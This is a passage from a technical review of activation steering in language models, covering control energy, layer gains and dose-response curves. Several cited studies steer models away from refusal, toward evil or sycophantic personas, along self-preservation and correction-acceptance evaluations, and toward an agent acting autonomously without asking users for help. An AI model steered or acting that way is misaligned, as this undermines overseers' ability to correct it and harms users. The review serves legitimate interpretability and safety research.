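This formula works even when W has no inverse, which happens when each layer has one steering vector and there are far fewer layers than entries in the activation vector. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the effect on the readout of a small push at every layer, so the engineer does not have to compute the full Jacobians. With one steering direction per layer, cᵀWc is the sum of the squared gains. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* uses this fact to divide steering among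 layers.

In the two-entry example, moving the first entry to 1 takes an energy of 0.33 if the second is allowed to change, and the second then moves to 0.58. Holding the second entry at zero raises the energy to 1.5, about 4.5 times as much. Suppose the first entry stands for refusing harmful requests and the second for refusing harmless ones. The lowest-energy way to make the model refuse more harmful requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones, and preventing that side effect takes much more energy.

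Every additional requirement rules out some of the inputs that would otherwise work, so the least energy can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. With one behavior to change and one to spare, the increase depends on

ρ = W₁₂ / √(W₁₁W₂₂)

which measures how closely the effects of the available inputs on the two readouts are linked. The energy rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ is 0.88, which gives the factor of 4.5. If ρ were zero, sparing the second behavior would take no extra energy, and at 0.99 it would take about 50 times as much. The number of inputs also sets a limit. With 32 layers and one steering direction in each, an engineer can set one readout and hold at most 31 others fixed, unless some of the readouts happen to move together.

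Measurements on a real model show that the side effects of steering can depend on which behavior is steered, though they do not test this formula. When Skifstad and colleagues used Activation-LQR to make Qwen-2.5-14B more truthful, a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness rose from 53 to 76, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. When they used the method to reduce toxic text from the same model, MMLU accuracy stayed within the margin of error.

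*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the shortest change to an activation that gives a desired effect with the change that gives the same effect while disturbing the model's other predictions least. In four base models, least-disturbing edits learned from four prompts carried over to eight new prompts for each objective. For equal effects on the original four prompts, these edits changed the model's predictions on reference text about three to six times less than the shortest edits did. A prior measurement of how unevenly the model responds to different directions predicted this advantage. The least-disturbing edit must be at least as long as the shortest one for the same first-order effect, as in the two-entry example, but the three- to sixfold figure measures disturbance, not the additional input.

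### Least energy after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, may come next, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

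*A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models* (Garg, abstract listed for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop) reports finite-horizon Gramians for a base model and for versions after each of these stages. Garg built the Gramians from linear maps fitted between each layer's activations and the next layer's. The minimum energy rose at every stage, and fewer directions had large eigenvalues. The easy and hard directions also rotated away from those of the base model. Garg concludes that steering remains possible after post-training but takes more energy unless engineers find the new easy directions.

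This result would matter for safety if it holds up, because engineers usually steer models that have been through all these stages. But the abstract is too brief to check it. It does not identify the models or their sizes, the input matrix or the target states, and it gives no energies or error bars. Any of these details could change the interpretation. For example, if the input matrix is the identity, no direction can be hard to reach in absolute terms, and a higher energy means only that the layers amplify pushes less.

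Activation length is another possible explanation. If post-training makes activations 10% longer and the target states scale by the same factor, the minimum energy rises by 21% even if the layers respond to pushes as before. The abstract does not mention any adjustment for activation length.

Fitted maps can also differ from Jacobians. If two entries of an activation always rise together in ordinary text, a fit to that data cannot separate their effects on the next layer. A steering vector can change one entry without the other, so the fitted map may predict ordinary activations well but mispredict the effect of steering.

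Garg also compares the least energy with the energy of the path the model actually took. By this measure, conversational prompts were less efficient than math prompts and needed more energy. However, an unsteered model receives no outside input, so its "actual" energy must come from a reconstruction that the abstract does not define. The comparison therefore provides little guidance on how hard it would be to steer a conversation.

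### Steerability during training

Other researchers have measured how well steering works at different points in training, without calculating energies. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, the first long study of this kind, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found that steering starts working late in training. They saved a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Crystal model every 15,000 training steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue so that it could hold a conversation. For each of six emotions, they found a direction that separated two contrasting sets of prompts, added it at the top ten layers, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the responses.

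Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could produce it. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, for which steering also had weaker effects. She and colleagues also steered toward correct answers on four reasoning and reading tests. This lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, although on two of the tests accuracy improved only at the last checkpoint.

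A year later, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a much earlier start. They built difference-in-means vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, without fine-tuning the checkpoints. Some of these vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed even earlier, but the model's text before that point was too incoherent or showed too little of the trait to build a vector. Steering toward evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

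The two studies differ in their models, traits, and how they set steering strength. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled every push to the typical activation length at the layer, which they found varies substantially over pretraining. She and colleagues used a fixed coefficient without this scaling. If activations became shorter during training, that could explain part of the late, sharp rise in Crystal. If they became longer, the fixed coefficient would have hidden part of the improvement. She and colleagues report that the most effective coefficient was about three times as large for Crystal as for Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, but they did not investigate why.

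Steering changed OLMo-3's behavior, but often only modestly. In one comparison of ways to build the evil vector, the standard method raised the average evil score by about 13 points on a 0-to-100 scale, from a baseline below 2. The results broadly held for a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. An AI judge scored the responses from both models, and the researchers checked a sample of the OLMo-3 judgments against human ratings.

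Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested vectors from the base model on OLMo-3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, the same sequence of stages that Garg lists. If behavior responded linearly, halving a vector's effect at a fixed strength would quadruple the energy needed for the same change. After SFT, the impolite vector became less effective but the others became more effective, whereas Garg's result might suggest a decline at every stage. The evil and sycophantic vectors became less effective after DPO, and RLVR made little further difference. The researchers suggest that the rise after SFT reflects easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but this does not explain the rise here, because all the vectors were extracted from base-model checkpoints.

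Vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final base-model vector was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). An exception was the evil trait in Apertus, where vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) found similar persistence in a narrower test. It tested released models from before and after post-training on 20,000-token sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) located directions that represent the model's estimate of the hidden state. Steering along these directions changed the model's predictions after post-training as it had before.

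Garg's result and these measurements can both be right. Garg's minimum energy depends on the whole Gramian and the chosen target states, while a persona vector tests one direction and one readout. Post-training could make most directions harder to reach and leave a few useful ones almost unchanged. Researchers could test this by calculating cᵀWc for a persona readout after each stage and checking whether its changes match the measured changes in steering effect.

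## Where to act: predicting which layers need the least input

If each layer has one steering direction and there is one readout to move, predicting each layer's gain (the change in the readout per unit of steering there) is enough to decide which layers to steer and how to divide the input among them. The most direct test so far is in Nettasinghe and Joseph's *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026). They predicted the gain of every layer in three GPT-2 models, measured the gains, and checked on the largest model whether the predictions saved energy.

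### Predicting and measuring the gains

Nettasinghe and Joseph used ten text-classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones or toxic comments from harmless ones. They computed a concept direction for each layer from up to 400 prompts per class. This direction is the difference between the classes' mean activations at the prompt's last token, scaled to length 1. Their readout is the projection of that token's final activation onto the last layer's concept direction.

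They used a separate set of up to 200 prompts per class to work out how pushes propagate through the model. They ran each prompt without steering, held the activations of all earlier tokens fixed, and linearized each layer around the last token's unsteered activation. Holding the earlier activations fixed does not distort a single forward pass, because steering the last token cannot change them.

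An activation in GPT-2-large has 1,280 entries, so each Jacobian has about 1.6 million. Nettasinghe and Joseph shrank each Jacobian to a 32-by-32 matrix by tracking deviations along only 32 directions per layer. One is the concept direction. To find the other 31, they passed typical pushes through averaged Jacobians and kept the directions that came out. These directions gave better predictions than random ones, especially on the harder tasks. For each prompt, they predicted a push's effect on the readout by multiplying the small matrices for all the layers it passes through, then averaged the results across prompts.

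To measure the gain at a layer, they added 0.1 times the concept direction to the last token's activation just before that layer in the full model. They then subtracted the same amount instead, and divided the difference between the two average readouts by 0.2. They repeated this at every layer, using prompts they had not used to make the predictions.

### Dividing the input among layers

Let h be the list of predicted gains and u the list of inputs, one per layer. For small inputs the readout changes by the dot product of h and u, and the least-energy way to change it by a target amount r is

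u = (r / ‖h‖²) h

Each layer receives input in proportion to its gain, and the total energy is r²/‖h‖². If a model has four layers with gains of 0.5, 2, 3 and 1, and the target is 1, then ‖h‖² is 14.25 and the total energy is 1/14.25, or about 0.07.

| Schedule | Inputs, first layer to last | Energy | Sum of input sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least energy | 0.035, 0.140, 0.211, 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.456 |
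| Uniform | 0.154 at each layer | 0.095 | 0.615 |
| Third layer only | 0, 0, 0.333, 0 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First layer only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 |

The third layer has the largest gain, but the least-energy schedule uses all four layers. Energy grows with the square of each input, so several small inputs take less energy than one large input. If we instead minimize the sum of the input sizes without squaring them, steering only the third layer is best. Whether to spread the input across layers therefore depends on how damage to the text grows with input size, which we can only learn from experiments on text.

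Squaring the input also makes every single-layer method look inefficient. GPT-2-large has 36 layers. If they all had the same gain, dividing the input equally among them would take 1/36 of the energy of steering one layer, without any knowledge of the layers. Uniform steering is a fairer benchmark because it takes more energy than the optimum only to the extent the gains differ. If a fifth of the layers had equal gains and the rest had none, uniform steering would take five times the minimum energy.

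Uniform steering does even worse when some gains are negative. If the first layer's gain were −0.5, the least-energy schedule would subtract the concept direction there and still need 0.070. Uniform steering would need 0.132 because part of its input would work against the rest. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found such reversals in practice, with the difference-in-means vector pushing behavior in the wrong direction at most layers on three of four tasks.

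### Results on GPT-2

On GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.99 or 1.00 for every task shown, where 1 means the two rankings of the layers are identical. Agreement stayed high over a broad range of push sizes. In some tasks the gain rose almost steadily toward the last layers, while in others it had a broad peak or plateau across the middle and late layers, so no fixed rule such as "steer at the last layer" would have suited every task.

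Agreement improved with model size, with a mean rank correlation of about 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. Not every task showed a clear increase, and three sizes of one model family are too few to show whether the trend continues in larger models.

With a push of only 0.1, the full Jacobians should predict the response closely, so the near-perfect agreement is not very surprising. The test also shows that 32 directions are enough and that average gains carry over to new prompts.

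For the energy test, Nettasinghe and Joseph scaled each schedule up until the full model's readout moved by 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. The schedule computed from the predicted gains needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task at every target. Uniform steering often needed two to five times as much. Steering only the last layer frequently needed about ten times as much, and steering a single early or randomly chosen layer often needed even more. The main comparisons leave out the best single layer found by a sweep, which many engineers would use. In the four-layer example, steering that layer takes only 1.6 times the least energy.

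These savings are for moving a projection by a small amount, and nobody checked whether the model's text changed. For example, the toxicity direction separates toxic comments the model reads from harmless ones, but moving an activation along it may not make the model less likely to write toxic text. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and its large version has fewer than a billion parameters and no safety training. The experiment supports the linear method for finding efficient layers, but it does not show how much steering keeps an assistant safe.

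### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests a related prediction on 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 words, it uses averaged Jacobians to find a direction that should make the model more likely to produce that word. In 18 of the models, steering along these directions at 53% of the model's depth made the chosen word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words. The linear prediction of how all the other words' probabilities would shift had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured shifts, compared with almost zero when the words were shuffled.

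That correlation concerns which words steering affects, not which layer responds most. The choice of layer can make a large difference. In Qwen3-8B, the one exception among the 19 models, steering succeeded for 52% of the words at 53% of the model's depth and for 98.7% at 73%.

A schedule based on average gains also relies on each layer responding similarly to different prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a score that reaches 1 when two Jacobians have the same dominant directions with matching strengths. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. Even for prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Average gains may therefore be least reliable for individual prompts in the middle layers, which people steer most often.

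Skifstad and colleagues also measured toxicity in generated text. Llama-3-8B wrote toxic continuations 5.14% of the time without steering. Activation-LQR reduced this to 0.12%, while a controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reduced it to 0.66%. This suggests that knowing how later layers transform a push helps in newer models, but the comparison does not test whether the Jacobians rank the layers correctly.

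### Power Steering

Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) also uses Jacobians, but to choose directions. Nettasinghe and Joseph fixed the direction at each layer and looked for the best layers, whereas Ayyub and Strand pick a source layer and a later target layer, then look for the direction at the source that changes the target activation most.

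If J is the Jacobian from source to target, a small push v at the source changes the target activation by Jv. If the engineer pushes only at the source layer, a push along the top right-singular vector of J produces the largest change at the target for a given control energy.

Writing out J for a large model would take a lot of compute, so Ayyub and Strand use power iteration, which gives the method its name, Power Steering. They start with random vectors, then repeatedly multiply them by JᵀJ and rescale them. Suppose J keeps the first entry of a push and halves the second. Starting from (1, 1), each round shrinks the second entry to a quarter of its size relative to the first, and after five rounds the vector points along (1, 0.001). In a real model, forward and backward passes compute JᵀJv for a vector v without writing out J. Finding several directions for one pair of layers takes about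 as much compute as 15 forward passes.

Ayyub and Strand tested Power Steering on Qwen3-14B with seven Anthropic evaluations of risky AI behavior. They compared it with Contrastive Activation Addition and with MELBO, which searches for the most disruptive push without linearizing the model. Power Steering and MELBO both changed behavior more than Contrastive Activation Addition did, and their effects carried over better between evaluations. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on answer probabilities and did slightly worse when another model judged the generated text, so the linear approximation loses little for finding directions in this model.

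*Power Steering*, a longer write-up from March 2026, gives reasons for caution. Its test on Qwen3-14B used 60 questions about accepting correction from humans and 60 about self-preservation. For Power Steering and MELBO, the author computed 12 candidate vectors each and chose those that shifted answers most strongly and steadily on the evaluation prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition had only one vector, so part of the difference in results may come from the other methods having more tries. The chosen Power Steering vector was number 9, so the direction with the largest effect on the target layer was not the most useful for changing behavior. Strong pushes along the Power Steering and MELBO vectors also made more answers unclear, which did not happen with Contrastive Activation Addition at any strength tested.

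The test on Qwen3-14B does not show whether Jacobians can pick the right layer. The author took source layer 7 and target layer 32 from a rule of thumb in the earlier work on MELBO, and used layer 22 for Contrastive Activation Addition because that layer had worked in previous experiments.

A study of Qwen3-8B comes closer to predicting which layers respond most to steering. For each pair of source and target layers, the author computed 12 vectors, steered the model with them, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Source layers from the early middle to the late middle had the most consistently large effects. Layers in the final third had less effect, and vectors from very early layers often produced incoherent text. But large probability changes were a poor guide to behavior, since they sometimes reflected only different formatting or a single nonsensical token.

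Most of these experiments also used pushes of one fixed size. The typical output length of one component in each layer varied about fiftyfold between layers, so the fixed size could by itself make late layers look unresponsive. Scaling each push to 0.35 times the activation length made the effects more even across layers.

### Comparing predictions with layer sweeps

In a layer sweep, researchers steer at each layer in turn and compare the resulting behavior. Sweeps and linear predictions mostly indicate that difference-in-means steering works poorly at the earliest layers. For instance, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that this method's effects were more erratic there. Trained vectors can be an exception. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found that a single vector trained by reinforcement learning recovered most of the gain in task performance when added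 at lower or intermediate layers.

Agreement is weaker for the late layers. On some GPT-2 tasks, the predicted and measured gains kept rising almost to the last layer, but behavioral sweeps usually show the best results in the middle layers, as Panickssery and colleagues' sweeps of Llama 2 did. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered emotions in three multimodal models and found that steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through. The emotions were easiest to read from activations anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through, so a layer where a concept is easy to detect may still be a bad place to steer. Power Steering's map of Qwen3-8B fits these sweeps better than the GPT-2 gain curves do, but these comparisons are across different models and behaviors.

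Part of the disagreement probably comes from what was measured. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured the effect on one token's final activation, which misses how a push at a middle layer affects later tokens through the cached keys and values. A push after the last layer has no such route. Consistent with this, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a trained vector at the last layer acted mainly by substituting tokens at the start of the response.

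If this explanation is right, steering late layers should work well when only the next token matters. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found this for short factual completions, such as naming a country from its capital. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 of 26 worked on these completions, while steering at the middle layer had no effect. Steering at the middle layer did work for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

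Billa predicted good layers without Jacobians by applying the model's output step to each layer's activations and checking how often it already gave the right answer. Across four models, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the steering effect was about 0.6 to 0.9. Accuracy and steering effect both tend to rise with depth, and when Billa controlled for layer position in Gemma-2-2B, using a slightly different measure, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51. Layers that amplified small random pushes most tended to be the worst for steering, with a rank correlation of −0.71, so general sensitivity is a bad substitute for the gain along the direction an engineer intends to use.

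Activation length can also change the ranking. Suppose the four layers in the earlier example have typical activation lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80. A push of 1% of that length would move the readout by 0.05, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.8, so the last layer would overtake the second. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating the typical activation length at each layer, but Nettasinghe and Joseph do not adjust the energies they report. Relative length is also an incomplete measure of how hard a layer is to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its pushes to the activation length, yet the text still became incoherent at 92% of the depth of a 2-billion-parameter model. At 86% of the depth of a 9-billion-parameter model, most of the features it tested needed stronger pushes than any it had tried.

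Sweeps support spreading the input over several layers, as the least-energy schedule does. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers five neighboring layers because a sweep showed that no single layer accounted for the effect. However, engineers who steer many layers often use the same strength at each. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses equal strength at every layer except the first and last, and suggests that steering more strongly in the middle might disrupt the model less. That proposal resembles a least-energy schedule for a model whose gains peak in the middle, but it has not been tested on generated text.

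A ranking of layers that is correct on average may be wrong for a particular prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, swept every layer for each prompt in 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's character and AI risk. They measured how fast the log-odds of the desired answer rose with steering strength, which is the gain when the answer is the readout. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using each prompt's own best layer raised the gain by an average of 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

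Those percentages are upper limits, because choosing the best of 32 or 40 layers for each prompt partly selects for noise. But Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt, and its choices worked better than the best fixed layer on new prompts, so at least some of the variation is real. Training it required testing every layer on every training prompt. A backward pass would estimate the same gains for a new prompt with a small fraction of that compute, but nobody has tested whether it would pick the same layers.

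## How strong: linear predictions and measured dose-response curves

The gains that rank layers also predict how strongly to steer. At a layer with gain g, a strength of α should change the readout by gα. The strength needed for a target shift r is then

α = r / g

With a gain of 0.5 and a target shift of 2, the required strength is 4. Doubling the strength should double the effect, and subtracting the vector should produce the opposite effect.

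In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph came close to testing this rule, but they found the overall strength by trial in the full model rather than calculating it. The correlation between their predicted and measured gains held for pushes from 0.01 to 0.5, which fits a proportional response. But correlation ignores overall scale. If every predicted gain were half the true one, the correlations would be just as high, and the formula would give twice the strength needed.

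### Probability and log-odds

A probability cannot exceed 1, so its response to steering must eventually flatten, but log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no such limit, so their response can stay linear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives that if an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and a concept's log-odds are a linear function of the activation, then steering adds an amount to the log-odds proportional to the steering strength, whatever the prompt.

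*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already made a similar case for the logit difference, the model's raw score for the desired answer minus its score for the undesired one. It defines steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference at several steering strengths, which estimates the gain. However, one can also fit a line to a curved response, and an average can hide prompts that respond the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both the slope over multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and the share of prompts on which steering backfires.

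Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.1, and each unit of steering adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal. One unit raises the probability to 0.23, two units to 0.45, four to 0.86 and five to 0.94. The second unit therefore adds 0.22, while the fifth adds only 0.08. Reaching 0.9 takes 4.4 units, but a straight-line prediction from the slope near zero steering, 0.09 per unit, would give 8.9.

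Log-odds can also respond nonlinearly to steering. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests of the larger Llama 2, subtracting the vector lowered the log-odds of accepting correction by 0.48, while adding it raised them by 1.30. We calculated these changes from average probabilities, which only approximates the change in average log-odds, but the difference between them seems too large to be explained by probabilities being limited to between 0 and 1.

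### Making doses comparable

Steering strengths of 60 and 7 can be the same dose in two models whose activations differ in length. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a Qwen model compressed to four-bit weights had activations about 430 units long at layer 10, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. A push of 60 units in the compressed model and a push of 7 in an uncompressed model of the same design are therefore both about 14% of the activation length.

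*How Far Can You Steer?* computes this ratio from the average activation length at each layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own activation length, so tokens with longer activations get larger pushes. Correcting for activation length matters most when comparing models, because activation length grows with model size (*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, 2026).

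Doses can also be measured in gaps between the class means that define the steering vector. A dose of one gap moves the average activation of one class to the average of the other. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses this unit to steer a vision-language model toward fear and other emotions. At the three layers it steers, activations are 244 to 391 units long, but the gaps between emotional and neutral activations are only 33 to 59. One gap is therefore a relative dose of about 0.14, so a starting dose of 0.5 would already be well outside the range of ordinary contrasts in the data. The paper warns that a push as long as the activation, or about seven gaps, would produce degenerate text.

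Neither unit guarantees that equal doses have equal effects. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tried pushes of 30% to 90% of the median activation length in most models, but Gemma 3, whose activations are far longer, needed a lower range. In *Look Before You Steer*, pushes scaled to the activation length were 2.5 times as long at layer 24 of the smaller model as at layer 22, which probably explains why steering at layer 24 produced incoherent text.

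### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a February 2026 paper by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, derives the shape of the response from a simplified language model. The paper divides the vocabulary into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and every token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another. The model stores one activation per context and turns it directly into next-token scores with a single matrix. The theory assumes that the trained model matches the probabilities in the data exactly.

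In this model, adding αv changes each token's score in proportion to α. The steered probability of a token z is proportional to

p(z) exp(αM(z))

where p(z) is its unsteered probability. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after contexts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the model's predictions. Stronger steering raises that average, so most tokens rise, peak and then fall. Tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and those with the lowest fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens in it.

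Suppose the target concept is happiness, and M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for all other words, which we treat as a single token.

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | Other words | Both happiness words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

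"Happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.25. The total for the two happiness words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, as the paper proves for any target concept. But at a strength of 5 the model produces almost nothing except "ecstatic", so it can no longer write a sentence.

The linear rule is only approximate even here. Near zero strength, the log-odds of a happiness word rise by 1.1 per unit, so the rule predicts that reaching a probability of 0.87 takes a strength of 3.7. It takes only 3, because steering shifts the mix of happiness words toward "ecstatic", which responds more strongly than "happy".

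The paper also proves how steering affects cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small α, the increase is approximately

½Vα²

where V is the variance of M over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because training has already brought cross-entropy to its minimum, where the slope is zero. Halving a small dose therefore halves the effect but cuts the cost to a quarter. Control energy also grows with the square of the input, so this result gives some support for using it as a stand-in for damage to the text, at least for small pushes along one direction at one layer.

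For strong steering, the paper analyzes a real transformer, which rescales the activation before producing its output. A very large steering vector dominates the activation, and the next-token probabilities approach fixed values that no longer depend on the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off as steering gets stronger.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau tested these predictions on 11 language models, from a few million to several billion parameters, with 12 concepts such as evil, joy and sycophancy. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of responses with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero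 strength in every model and leveled off at large strengths.

The theory predicts the shapes of these curves, but an engineer still has to find the strengths at which a particular model's curves bend. The paper recommends first finding the largest strength that does not cause obvious degeneration, then choosing the strength below it that increases the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set limit. The peaks also differ between contexts, which is a reason to adapt strength to the prompt, as Finlayson and colleagues did by aiming each activation at the next basin.

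### Where the response stops being linear

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over a wide range of strengths. For each prompt, they measured the log-odds between two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. The log-odds first grew roughly in proportion to strength, then the curve bent and finally flattened. Fine-tuning the weights by increasing amounts produced the same three stages.

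The limits on probability cannot explain why log-odds flatten, but the rescaling of activations in a real transformer may. Xu and colleagues propose a related explanation, that strong pushes move activations outside the region that later layers can process reliably. They also tracked the combined probability of the two answers to measure whether the model could still do the task. This probability was highest near zero strength, stayed close to that level over a narrow range, and then declined. The measure is strict because a good answer that is worded differently counts against the model.

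A gain measured at one strength may mislead even when steering leaves the text intact. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models toward or away from refusal, in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools. Pinto fitted an S-shaped dose-response curve to each case and compared the midpoints, the strengths that produce half the full effect. The table leaves out two cases that failed Pinto's checks.

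| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, toward refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |

If effects were proportional to steering strength in both settings, the ratio of the effect on the agent to the effect in chat would be the same at every strength. For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, this ratio ranged from about 10 to 0.8. In all five cases where Pinto examined the ratio, steering seemed stronger in the agent at one strength and weaker at another. Differences in activation length did not explain the shifts in midpoint. Llama is the worrying case for safety because a strength chosen in chat could be too weak for the agent,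 although Pinto could not rule out in one secondary analysis that its midpoint shift was zero.

These results support the linear rule for log-odds at small doses, but they do not give a cutoff for "small" that holds across models. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, effects kept increasing up to a dose of about 14% of the activation length, but this does not show that they increased linearly. An engineer can test for linearity by measuring the effect at a small dose and at twice that dose. If the second effect is about double the first, the estimated gain is reliable at least over that range. If not, extrapolating to a larger dose is unsafe.

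### When more steering reduces the behavior

As steering gets stronger, the target behavior in generated text can peak and then decline. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits and imitations of public figures. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each response for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily from the start and approached zero at large coefficients.

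This inverted U is compatible with the S-shaped curve in the theory. The theory describes the probability of words related to a concept, which can keep rising while the text becomes incoherent, and a judge may find little sign of the trait in incoherent text. On the falling side of the inverted U, more steering produces less of the behavior, the opposite of what the linear rule predicts.

The height and position of the peak depended on the behavior. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors peaked at lower scores than personas or formatting habits, and declined earlier. A few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. The length of a steering vector, which is the distance between the average positive and negative activations, did not predict how well it worked (correlation −0.05). For a vegan persona, the coefficient could be higher before quality collapsed when the vector was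 built from more examples, so the position of the peak also depends on how noisy the vector is.

Fitting a curve through strengths at which the output has become incoherent can produce a false result. In one of the two cases Pinto excluded, OLMo-2-7B was steered toward refusal while acting as an agent. Steering had almost its full effect at a strength of 30 and none at 43, where the output was incoherent. The fitted midpoint was 37, which made the agent appear to need much more steering than the chat model. Judged by the strength at which the measured response first crossed the halfway point, the agent appeared to need less.

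In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found several response patterns in one larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap built vectors for five traits of AI agents and ran the model on 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, edit files or ask the user for help. The table shows the average number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, and the share of scenarios with no tool calls of any kind.

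| Multiplier | Autonomy vector: calls | Autonomy vector: no calls | Tool-use vector: calls | Tool-use vector: no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The autonomy vector's effect followed an inverted U. At multiplier 2, the model mostly stopped asking for help and acted on its own, and at 5 it made no tool calls at all. The deference vector's effect also peaked and then collapsed, but over a narrower range.

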